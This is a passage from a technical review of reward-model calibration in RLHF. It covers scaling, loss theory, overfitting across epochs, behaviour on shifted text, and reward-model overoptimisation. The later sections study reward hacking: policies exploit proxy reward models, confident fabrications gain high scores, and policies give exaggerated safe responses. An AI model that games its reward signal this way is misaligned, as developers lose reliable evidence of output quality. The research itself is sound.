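Scaling also helps when the training signal doesn't come from human choices. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters that were trained to tell whether two texts came from the same language model, using texts from many models. A second, much smaller stage of training used human rankings. Performance followed a nearly perfect power law in computing power, so each doubling improved it by nearly the same proportion. On preference tests, the 7-billion-parameter model beat Wang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model by an average of 5.8 points.

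Dou and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry loss in both stages, but the probabilities mean different things. In the first stage, σ(Δ) is the predicted probability that one text rather than another comes from the same language model as a reference text. A model could be perfectly calibrated for that task and still be no use for predicting what people prefer. Any calibration to human choices has to come from the second stage, so the power law is not evidence that this calibration improves with scale.

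### What each study varied and measured

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Training data | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 117 million, 417 million, 1.3 billion | Up to 92,858 comparisons of summaries | Reliability plots against human choices | Calibration better with larger models and more data |
| Bai and colleagues | Seven sizes, 13 million to 52 billion | About 140,000 chat comparisons | Accuracy by size; calibration by type of data | Accuracy rose log-linearly; calibration very good on helpfulness, slightly underconfident on the mixture |
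| *RewardUQ* | 0.6 to 32 billion | 62,000, 77,000 or 273,000 comparisons from different sources | ECE on RewardBench | Mostly below 0.10, with no steady trend by size |
| Thies and colleagues | Leaderboard models, not analysed by size | Different for each model | ECE and accuracy on RewardBench 2 | More accurate models tended to be better calibrated |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Up to 15 million pairs of forum answers | Log loss on 12 test sets | Fell on tests of flawed answers; no improvement with more data on subjective tests |
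| Dou and colleagues | 1.8 and 7 billion | Texts from many language models, then human rankings | Performance by computing power; accuracy on preference tests | Power-law improvement; calibration to human choices not measured |

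## Why more data and larger models tend to improve calibration

Training on log loss sets the scale of a reward model's scores correctly for its training comparisons. Scale errors on new comparisons therefore come mainly from differences between the training data and the new data, and these differences shrink as the dataset grows. The effect of model size is harder to explain, because a larger model can learn real patterns from fewer labels but can also memorise more labels.

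### What training does to the scale of the scores

The final layer of a reward model is linear, so multiplying its weights by a number a multiplies every score difference by a too. Let Y be 1 if the person chose the first output and 0 if not. The average training loss at scale a is

L(a) = −(1/n) Σ [Y log σ(aΔ) + (1 − Y) log(1 − σ(aΔ))],

and its derivative is

L′(a) = −(1/n) Σ Δ(Y − σ(aΔ)).

The model's actual scores correspond to a = 1. If training has reached a minimum, changing the scale cannot lower the loss, so the derivative at a = 1 is zero. The average of Δ(Y − σ(Δ)) over the training comparisons is then zero, and the calibration slope on the training data is exactly 1. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the loss is convex in a and has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one comparison wrong. They trace the idea to David Cox,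 who used a fitted scale in 1958 to test whether probabilities vary too much or too little.

A slope of 0.7 on held-out data means either that training did not end at a minimum of the loss or that score differences predict choices less well on new pairs than on the training pairs.

A slope of 1 does not guarantee calibration, even on the training data. Suppose half of the training comparisons have a score difference of 1 and half a difference of 2. The model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring output 73% and 88% of the time, but they choose it 77% and 86% of the time. The errors are +4 and −2 points. Weighted by the score difference, they sum to zero (1 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.02 = 0), so the slope is 1 even though both predictions are wrong.

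### Corrections that rescaling cannot make

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument from rescaling to any function of the model's predictions. It proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such function would lower its expected log loss. If people choose an output with frequency q whenever the model predicts p, replacing p with q removes the miscalibration term KL(q‖p) from the loss on those pairs. In the example above, changing 73% to 77% and 88% to 86% would lower the loss by about 0.003 on average. A model can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible predictor, because the condition only concerns adjustments to its existing predictions.

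They also prove an approximate version. Let G be the largest reduction in expected log loss from adding a gradual correction to Δ, one that never exceeds 4 and changes by at most 1 per point of score difference. Let C be the largest average of (Y − σ(Δ)) · w(Δ) over all weights w that stay between −1 and 1 and change by at most ¼ per point. C is a measure of miscalibration related to smooth ECE, and

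2C² ≤ G ≤ 4C.

If no gradual correction can lower the loss by more than 0.005, then C is at most 0.05. Conversely, a model with a large G cannot be close to calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that ordinary training should already have found any easy improvement to a deep network's predictions, because the network could carry out a simple correction with a few extra layers. This argument has a gap for Bradley–Terry reward models, because the network scores each output separately. Suppose outputs A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the model is right about differences of 1 but overconfident about differences of 2. Lowering the difference between A and C to 1.8 forces at least one of the smaller differences below 1, because the two must add up to 1.8. The network can always rescale every score difference Δ by the same factor, but most other corrections to Δ are not always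 possible.

A reward model can reach the lowest loss that the Bradley–Terry formula allows and still be miscalibrated. If people choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, neither option in a pair will be chosen more than 95% of the time on average. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on such choices will tend to be overconfident about the most lopsided pairs and underconfident about closer ones, however much data it has.

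Logistic regression can fail in a similar way. In an example from Błasiok and colleagues, one class has inputs spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 50% from −1 to 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which is badly miscalibrated here. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve has a lower loss because it separates the classes better.

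### The gap between training data and new data

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the calibration error on test data into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

The second term is the calibration generalisation gap. When several kinds of image classifier were trained to tell cars from trucks, their training ECE was close to zero almost throughout, even while they still made many mistakes on their training images. The gap was never larger than the difference between test error and training error. Both are observations about image classifiers, and the paper does not claim that they hold universally.

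Such a bound is plausible because a model that is calibrated on its training data has an average confidence equal to its training accuracy. If it is equally confident on new data, its average confidence exceeds its test accuracy by the drop in accuracy from training to test. The excess is smaller if the model is less confident on new data.

*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that a model's binned calibration error is similar on training and test data if the model behaves similarly on both across a broad family of tests, not just in average error. The remaining question is when models generalise in this strong sense.

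The natural check for reward models is to compare the training and test lines in Gleave and Irving's plots, but the paper doesn't give numbers for the difference.

### How more data closes the gap

A simple example shows how the number of labels affects calibration. Suppose comparisons fall into many kinds, such as a short correct answer against a long vague one, and for each kind people prefer the first sort of output at some true rate q. Suppose also that these rates follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, which has density 6q(1 − q), a peak at 50% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The reward model has m labels for each kind and makes one prediction per kind. It minimises its training loss by predicting the share of that kind's labels that favour the first sort of output.

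These predictions are perfectly calibrated on the training data, because each one equals the observed share. On new choices they are too extreme. If k of the m labels favour the first output, the average true rate among such kinds is

(k + 2)/(m + 4),

as if the data contained four more labels, split evenly. Kinds with an observed share of 80% have reached it partly by luck, and the fewer the labels, the larger the part that luck played.

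| Labels per kind | True average where the observed share is 80% | Kinds with unanimous labels | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new choices | ECE on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.7% | 21% | 75.7% | 64.3% | 0.114 |
| 50 | 77.8% | 0.4% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 0.014 |
| 500 | 79.8% | 0.005% | 68.8% | 68.7% | 0.0015 |

Ten times as many labels cut the ECE by a factor of 8 to 10. Accuracy improves much less, from 64.3% to 68.7%, and more data cannot raise it above 68.75%. In every row, the ECE equals the drop in accuracy from training data to new choices, apart from rounding. The column of unanimous labels matters for log loss because the model predicts 0% or 100% for those kinds, and a single choice that contradicts such a prediction makes the log loss infinite. With five labels, a fifth of all kinds are unanimous. The true rate for kinds with five labels out of five averages only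 78%.

When data is scarce, a model becomes overconfident if its predictions follow the observed shares too closely. Anything that pulls the predictions towards 50% reduces the overconfidence, including weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and stopping training early. For example, a model that predicted (k + 2)/(m + 4) would be calibrated even with five labels per kind.

A real reward model is closer to logistic regression than to a model with a separate prediction for each kind of pair. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) study logistic regression with d inputs and n examples, where the inputs follow a normal distribution and the true label probabilities follow a logistic model. They prove that when d and n are both large and d/n is small, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level, by an amount roughly proportional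 to d/n, so doubling the data roughly halves the overconfidence. This happens because random errors in the fitted weights add variation to the predictions that is unrelated to the true probabilities.

The theorem applies most directly to reward models that leave the language model unchanged and train only a linear final layer. The score difference is a weighted sum of the differences between the language model's internal representations of the two outputs. If each representation consists of 4,096 numbers, d/n is 0.41 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.04 with 100,000. Real representations are not normally distributed, but Bai, Mei and colleagues found the same overconfidence in experiments on real data. The theorem does not cover training the whole network, which involves far more parameters than comparisons.

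This explanation also implies the opposite of the observed trend for model size. Larger language models usually have wider internal representations, which raises d, so a larger model trained on the same comparisons should be more overconfident unless something else compensates.

### What a larger pretrained model can add

A stronger language model most likely improves calibration by using labels on one pair to predict preferences on similar pairs. It might represent a wrong date in a biography much like a wrong date in a history answer, so that labels on one improve its predictions for the other. In the Beta(2,2) example, suppose ten kinds of pair have the same true rate and five labels each. A model that represents all ten alike effectively has 50 labels for one kind, and its ECE falls from 0.114 to 0.014 without any new data.

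Pretraining reduces the number of labels a model needs. Gleave and Irving cite experiments by Ziegler and colleagues in which 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a language model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. This result measures the quality of the policy's outputs, not the calibration of the reward model.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to what a model learned in pretraining. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, trained reward models from many starting models. Larger reward models generally did better, but on mathematics those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. *RewardUQ* similarly reports that model size and the choice of starting model had the greatest influence on performance.

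A larger model may also need fewer updates, which would leave it less time to memorise. The formula that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic fitted to their helpfulness data gives some indirect support for this, since it implies that a model four times as large reaches the same accuracy with about half as many comparisons. They trained for one epoch, so half the comparisons also means half the updates at the same batch size.

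*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains why few updates might help. It analyses a simplified reward model that stores one score per output, with all scores equal at the start. After one training step, each score has moved in proportion to the output's wins minus its losses. The score of an output that won its only comparison moves slightly, while the score of one that won 700 of 1,000 moves 400 times as far. Stopping early therefore keeps predictions moderate for outputs with few comparisons. However, if models of every size train for a full epoch, they all make the same number of updates. The fact that larger models need fewer updates can then help only if developers stop training them sooner.

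### Small models can be calibrated too

A model can be calibrated without telling pairs apart, so extra capacity can improve discrimination without improving calibration. In the earlier population of 90/10 and even pairs, a small model that predicts 70% for every pair has an ECE of zero and a log loss of 0.61. A larger model that distinguishes the two groups and predicts 90% for the first and 50% for the second also has an ECE of zero, but its log loss is 0.51.

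The larger model also has to estimate two rates with half the labels for each, which is harder. If it also draws distinctions that don't affect people's choices, each one divides the labels further and makes the predictions noisier. A larger model is therefore likely to be better calibrated only if its distinctions are real and there are enough labels to estimate a rate for each group.

Low capacity alone therefore does not explain why the smaller models in Gleave and Irving's plots were less well calibrated, and they do not offer an explanation. The smaller models may have relied on cues that worked less well on new summaries, or may have fitted the data badly in a way that rescaling could not repair. Calibration plots for the training comparisons could help distinguish these problems, because the first would appear only on new data and the second on both.

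### When a model fits every label

The argument about scale assumed that the model gets at least one training comparison wrong. If it gets all of them right, the derivative becomes

L′(a) = −(1/n) Σ |Δ| · σ(−a|Δ|),

which is negative at every scale. Larger scores always lower the training loss, and there is no minimum. The table shows what happens if every score difference starts at 2 and the model is right about 70% of new pairs.

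| Scores multiplied by | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | ECE on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.018 | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 2.40 | 0.30 |

As the scores grow, the ECE approaches the error rate on new pairs, which is 30% here. Carrell and colleagues point out that the same happens to any network that keeps training after it fits all its labels.

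Preference data makes the problem worse because most pairs have only one label. As in the Beta(2,2) example with m = 1, a model flexible enough to treat each pair as its own kind predicts 100% for every choice it has seen, while the true average rate for those choices is 60%. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example with three outputs whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first and second outputs but only one of the first and third. That single label has a 27% chance of being wrong, and whether or not it is, minimising the loss drives the score difference between those two outputs to infinity.

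Annotator agreement gives a rough test for memorisation. Annotators disagree often enough in Ouyang and colleagues' data that even a perfect model would reach only about 84% accuracy, so a model whose training accuracy is well above that must have memorised some of the labels.

### Image classifiers and language models

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that larger image classifiers were more overconfident. This well-known result seems to contradict the trend in reward models, and the usual explanation for it is memorisation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, ECE grew substantially as networks got deeper or wider, even as their error rate fell. A 5-layer network of an older design was well calibrated, while a modern 110-layer one was far too confident.

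Guo and colleagues also followed a 110-layer network through several hundred epochs. After they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250, its log loss on test images began to rise even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, which means its probability estimates were getting worse while it chose the right category more often. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found a similar change in a different network, whose test log loss and ECE both started to rise at epoch 150. Guo and colleagues note that their experiments do not establish a cause. But stronger weight decay improved calibration, even beyond the point where accuracy was best, as one would expect if inflated scores were the problem.

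Later work found better calibration in larger and newer models. Minderer and colleagues showed that recent image classifiers were often both accurate and well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that calibration improved with model size.

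Błasiok and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much data the models had. The older image classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so lowering the training loss eventually stopped lowering the test loss. With a huge dataset and little repetition, the two losses stay almost the same. In a single pass, the model trains only on examples it hasn't seen before, so inflating the scores lowers the loss on those examples only if it would also lower the loss on other new ones.

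Carrell and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this idea directly. They trained some models for 100 epochs on 10,000 images and others for one pass over a million, so the number of updates was the same. With repeated images, a model was well calibrated early on, with an ECE below 0.05 while its error was still above 20%, but it then became overconfident and ended with an ECE close to its test error. With fresh images, ECE stayed at about 0.05 or less across a wide range of error rates.

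One result from Minderer and colleagues fits this explanation less well. When they fixed the number of training steps, pretraining on fewer images meant more repetition but did not significantly change calibration. However, they varied only the pretraining, and the classifiers' later training on the target images may have affected calibration more.

Single-epoch training can therefore explain why large models need not be overconfident, but not why they would be better calibrated than small ones. If a single pass keeps the generalisation gap near zero at every size, small and large models should both be well calibrated. Any further advantage for larger models must have another cause, such as better use of limited data.

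Poor calibration in a chat assistant is weak evidence about the calibration of the reward model used to train it. According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but reinforcement learning damages this calibration. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward instead of minimizing log loss, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. A reward model also starts from a language model, but it is then trained to minimize log loss on observed choices.

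### Reward models trained for several epochs

Many developers train reward models for a single epoch because they expect overfitting after that. *RLBFF* (2025) gives this reason for training its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch, but it trains reward models that generate a written "yes" or "no" for three epochs. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward models were trained on the same data a second time.

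In a more controlled experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on prompts and responses from Anthropic's public dataset. They drew the labels at random from the probabilities predicted by a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The log loss on test data began to rise after one or two epochs. Inflated scores would raise log loss, but worse discrimination could too, and they did not measure calibration separately.

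Their remedy partly supports the first explanation. After each epoch, they replaced every label with a mixture of 30% of the old label and 70% of the model's own prediction. If the label is 1 and the model predicts 60%, the new target is 0.72, and the score difference that minimizes the loss is 0.94 instead of infinity. With these targets, the test loss kept falling until training converged. *Command A* also keeps the best score difference finite, at 6.9, by using a target of 0.999 for its most reliable labels.

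Other results suggest that a second epoch can be harmless or even useful. *RewardBench 2* reports that eight of its 18 best reward models trained for two epochs, and that extra epochs did not inherently harm the policies trained with those models. These results concern accuracy and policy quality, so calibration could still have worsened. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network, for example, became more accurate while its log loss rose.

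Training for a single epoch does not ensure calibration. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted within one epoch because many of its comparisons shared a prompt, so later ones were not really new to it. Training on a small dataset can also end before the score differences have grown large enough, which leaves the model underconfident. That might be why Anthropic's reward models were slightly underconfident on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, which they were trained on for only one epoch, but Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

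Gleave and Irving trained for several epochs in at least some of their experiments, but they do not state how many they used for the models in the calibration grid. If the models trained on small datasets repeated their data more often, part of the benefit of more data could come from less repetition.

The table separates what has a proof from what rests on measurements or conjecture.

| Claim | General support | Evidence from reward models |
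|---|---|---|
| The calibration slope on training data is 1 at a minimum of the training loss | Proof | Follows from the linear final layer |
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction to its predictions lowers its expected log loss | Proof | Applies to any model, but Bradley–Terry training may not find every correction |
| More data reduces overconfidence | Proof for logistic regression under strict assumptions | Gleave and Irving's plots agree but give no size for the effect |
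| The calibration gap is no larger than the accuracy gap | Measurements on image classifiers | Plots of training and test data, without figures for the gap |
| Larger pretrained models are better calibrated because they share evidence between pairs | Conjecture | Larger models reach a given accuracy with fewer comparisons |
| Repeated epochs cause overconfidence | Measurements on image classifiers | Test log loss rises after one or two epochs, without separate calibration results |

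## Calibration on unfamiliar text and after optimisation

A reliability plot is evidence of a reward model's calibration only for the kind of text and range of scores tested. Developers routinely go beyond both when they use the model to score text from new policies and train those policies to reach scores that few of the original outputs had.

### Translated and damaged text

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an open reward model on the summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. The model had been trained on similar English text. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original human labels.

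| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

The model was poorly calibrated even in English. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell only from about 87% on English text to 86% with translated summaries, while its accuracy fell by almost 7 points. Translating only the posts narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, because confidence fell by more.

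In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random. Slight damage reduced accuracy faster than confidence. With heavy damage, confidence also fell sharply, and the model became better calibrated than on intact text. This improvement is not very reassuring, because predicting about 50% for two pieces of gibberish is easy, and LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original labels still apply to such text. Miscalibration is more dangerous on text that differs only slightly from the training data, which probably includes a new policy's fluent outputs. However, the study covers only one reward model.

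### From scores to win rates

A calibrated reward model can forecast how often people will prefer one policy to another. For many prompts, the developer samples one output from each policy, converts the score difference to a probability and averages the results:

forecast win rate = (1/N) Σ σ(r(new policy's output) − r(reference policy's output)).

Averaging the scores instead can give a misleading win rate, as in the earlier example with three outputs. Suppose the new policy's output scores 4 points higher on half the prompts and 2 points lower on the other half. The average difference is 1 point, which corresponds to a win rate of 73%. But the new policy should win 98% of the time on the first half and 12% on the second, which averages to 55%.

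Win rates are often given as Elo ratings. A lead of E Elo points means a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−E/400)), which equals σ(Δ) when E = (400/ln 10)Δ, so each score point is worth about 174 Elo points. In the example, the correct forecast of 55% is a lead of 35 Elo points, while using the average score gives 174.

### Forecasts against crowdworkers' choices

Bai and colleagues checked forecasts of this kind during reinforcement learning. They saved snapshots of a policy as it trained, and crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots at a time, choosing between their replies at every turn. The reward model's predicted ratings were much higher than the ratings fitted to the crowdworkers' choices. To find out why, the researchers computed two more sets of ratings.

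| Rating | Conversations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original forecast | Held-out prompts | Average reward-model score |
| 2. Forecast on the real chats | Crowdworkers' chats | Average reward-model score |
| 3. Reward model's choices | Crowdworkers' chats | Which reply scored higher |
| 4. Crowdworkers' choices | Crowdworkers' chats | Which reply people chose |

Switching from held-out prompts to the real chats removed a significant part of the gap. For the original forecast, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the chats, the two snapshots wrote all the assistant's replies, so the conversations were different.

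Ratings 2 and 3 were similar, but both were higher than people's choices implied. Bai and colleagues attribute part of this to the reward model's errors on the policy's outputs. Some of the gap would appear even with perfect predictions, though, because rating 3 counts a predicted 55% chance of winning as a full win. Suppose a later snapshot's replies score 0.5 points higher on average, the difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, and the predicted probabilities are all correct. People then choose the later snapshot 60% of the time, a lead of 72 Elo points. The reward model scores the later snapshot's reply higher in 69% of pairs, a lead of 140, and the difference in average score converts to a lead of 87.

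Long chains of comparisons are another source of error, because people's preferences may not add up the way score differences do. If response A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C, Bai and colleagues expect A's real lead over C to be less than 4 points, even when both 2-point leads are calibrated.

### Splitting the data in half

Tests with crowdworkers are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored the outputs with the other, which the policies could not exploit directly.

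The two reward models agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the one used to train the policy gave the higher scores. This resembles ordinary overfitting, except that the policy is fitting the quirks of a reward model instead of those of a dataset.

The researchers ran this test with seven sizes of policy and seven sizes of second reward model, and concluded that larger reward models are more robust. One reason is that the larger ones separated strong policies from weak ones more clearly. That is weak evidence by itself, since a model whose scores are more spread out would do the same. Stronger evidence is that policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the largest one, which had 52 billion parameters, although no people judged these policies.

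Disagreement between the models trained on the two halves is a useful warning, but agreement proves little because both models can share a flaw. For example, both would learn the crowdworkers' preference for broken web links. The 150,000-sample figure is specific to this experiment, which limited replies to 32 tokens.

A policy's scores can leave the tested range on one kind of prompt before another. At an earlier stage of the project, the policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the training comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were still well inside it. Many of these policies gave the same exaggerated responses to anything sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their data collection. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, so the comparisons contained little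 information about what a really good answer to a harmful request looks like.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

Selection can make scores misleading even if nothing about the text changes. Suppose the true quality of a policy's outputs follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score equals quality plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the scores have a variance of 1.25. A developer who samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick outputs whose scores were raised by noise.

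| Outputs sampled | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 2.62 | 2.10 |

The quality is always 80% of the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both averages at zero,

expected quality = score × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)) = score × 1/1.25.

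If quality is on the Bradley–Terry scale, an output of quality 1.97 would beat one of quality 0 in 88% of comparisons, and an output of quality 1.58 would beat it in 83%.

Multiplying all the scores by 0.8 removes the problem. Outputs with a given score then have an expected quality equal to that score, and the best of 16 has both a score and an expected quality of 1.58. The same holds whenever expected quality equals the score at every score for each prompt. Because the samples are independent, learning the other 15 scores doesn't change an output's expected quality, which still equals its own score. The choice depends only on the scores, so the winner's expected quality also equals its score.

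The condition has to hold for each prompt because selection changes which prompts the high-scoring outputs come from. Before selection, most outputs that score 2 might come from prompts where scores vary widely. After selection, many also come from prompts where scores vary less. If the reward model overrates outputs from one group of prompts and underrates outputs from the other, errors that cancelled before selection no longer cancel.

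Scores that equal expected quality can also give slightly inaccurate choice probabilities. In the example with rescaled scores, each output's true quality still varies around its score. Because of this variation, people would choose an output that scores 2 points higher about 86% of the time, rather than the 88% given by σ(2).

Preference probabilities stay calibrated after selection if the predicted probability σ(Δ) is right for every combination of two scores on each prompt. An ordinary reliability plot doesn't test this because it groups pairs only by their score difference. Pairs that score 0 and 1 fall in the same bin as pairs that score 4 and 5, and may be numerous enough to hide errors on the higher-scoring pairs. Bai and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as the threshold rose. But two high-scoring replies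 usually have similar scores, so a calibrated model would also be less confident about them. We would need to compare confidence with accuracy on those pairs to know whether calibration got worse.

Reinforcement learning can break the condition, because it changes which texts get a given score. Suppose that 98% of the starting policy's outputs with a score of 3 are careful answers worth 3.04, and 2% are confident fabrications worth 1. Their average worth is 3, which matches the score. If fabrications are easier to produce, they may make up half of the outputs that score 3 after training. Those outputs are then worth about 2 on average, although the reward model hasn't changed.

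### When more optimisation makes outputs worse

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured how far this can go. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against the proxy models.

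They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For the best of n samples it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

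where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For the best of n, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the gain available and the distance at which it is reached. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The scale of the proxies' scores does not explain the decline. The gold model's labels recorded only which output was better, not the model's confidence, so proxies trained on them were miscalibrated. The researchers therefore rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on validation data, but the gap between proxy and gold scores still grew as optimisation continued. The noise in the best-of-16 example does not explain the decline either, because quality always rises with the score in that example, so something else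 must be wrong with the highest-scoring text.

Larger proxies and more data both led to better gold scores. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally did so faster. Quadrupling the amount of data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data.

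A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. Retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

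### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a policy that may diverge from the original by at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The argument assumes, for simplicity, that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of N draws is on average about s√(2 log N) above the mean, and picking it produces a divergence of about log N. If divergence is limited to K, the gain is therefore at most s√(2K). The data also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the gain cannot be much more than that of picking the best of 2M. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by 2.3, so they justify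 at most about 2.3 more units of divergence.

In the proofs, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, however strongly the developer optimises. The gain levels off once the information in the data is exhausted, but it doesn't fall. A decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments requires a proxy that is wrong on average about the texts the optimised policy produces.

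To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used the nested training sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons described earlier, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They used each trained proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the peak average gold reward across all numbers of responses. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

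These results establish that the gains grow very slowly, but not which exact formula they follow. For the smallest proxy, √log M and log M were statistically indistinguishable, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were random. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by a factor of only 1.4.

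Model size does not appear in the law. The same form fitted all three sizes, but a good fit does not show how much reward a larger proxy earns. The theory also assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a label on one gives no information about another, however good the model's representations are. It therefore leaves out the most plausible advantage of a larger model, which is generalising better from labelled responses to new ones.

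The experiment provides limited evidence about reinforcement learning for two reasons. The researchers used the gold reward to find the best number of responses, which a developer with only a proxy cannot do, and every response came from the original policy. They also reweighted those responses towards high proxy scores, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but no policy learned to write new kinds of text. They propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

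### Reward models that overrate particular policies

The problem can be visible even in existing policies. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five popular reward models to score many chatbots' answers to the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark, then compared the chatbots' average scores with their Elo ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The two were strongly correlated overall, but some chatbots scored far higher than their Elo ratings warranted.

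The most extreme case was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, trained on preference data with a method called SimPO. Its Elo rating was 1216, against 1272 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so people should have preferred it about 42% of the time. The mismatch Zhu, Tan and colleagues report for one of the reward models, Skywork-Reward, implies a forecast of about 79%, which corresponds to a lead of about 230 Elo points rather than a deficit of 56.

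The 42% is an estimate, because Arena users write their own prompts and the rating averages over all of them. It is fairly stable, since later ratings of 1278 and 1316 imply 45%. The mismatch was larger on factual questions than in mathematics, but the comparison used one overall rating for every subject, so some of that gap may reflect real differences between subjects.

The overrated chatbots had all been through preference training, which suggests a shared cause, and Zhu, Tan and colleagues point to common training methods or datasets. Style is probably part of the cause. In one set of paired answers from the two chatbots, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers Skywork-Reward scored higher as in those it scored lower, and bold text 1.2 times as often. A reliability plot that pools many chatbots could easily hide this kind of error, so a developer comparing two policies should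 check calibration on pairs of answers from those two.

### Whether a reward model can flag its own errors

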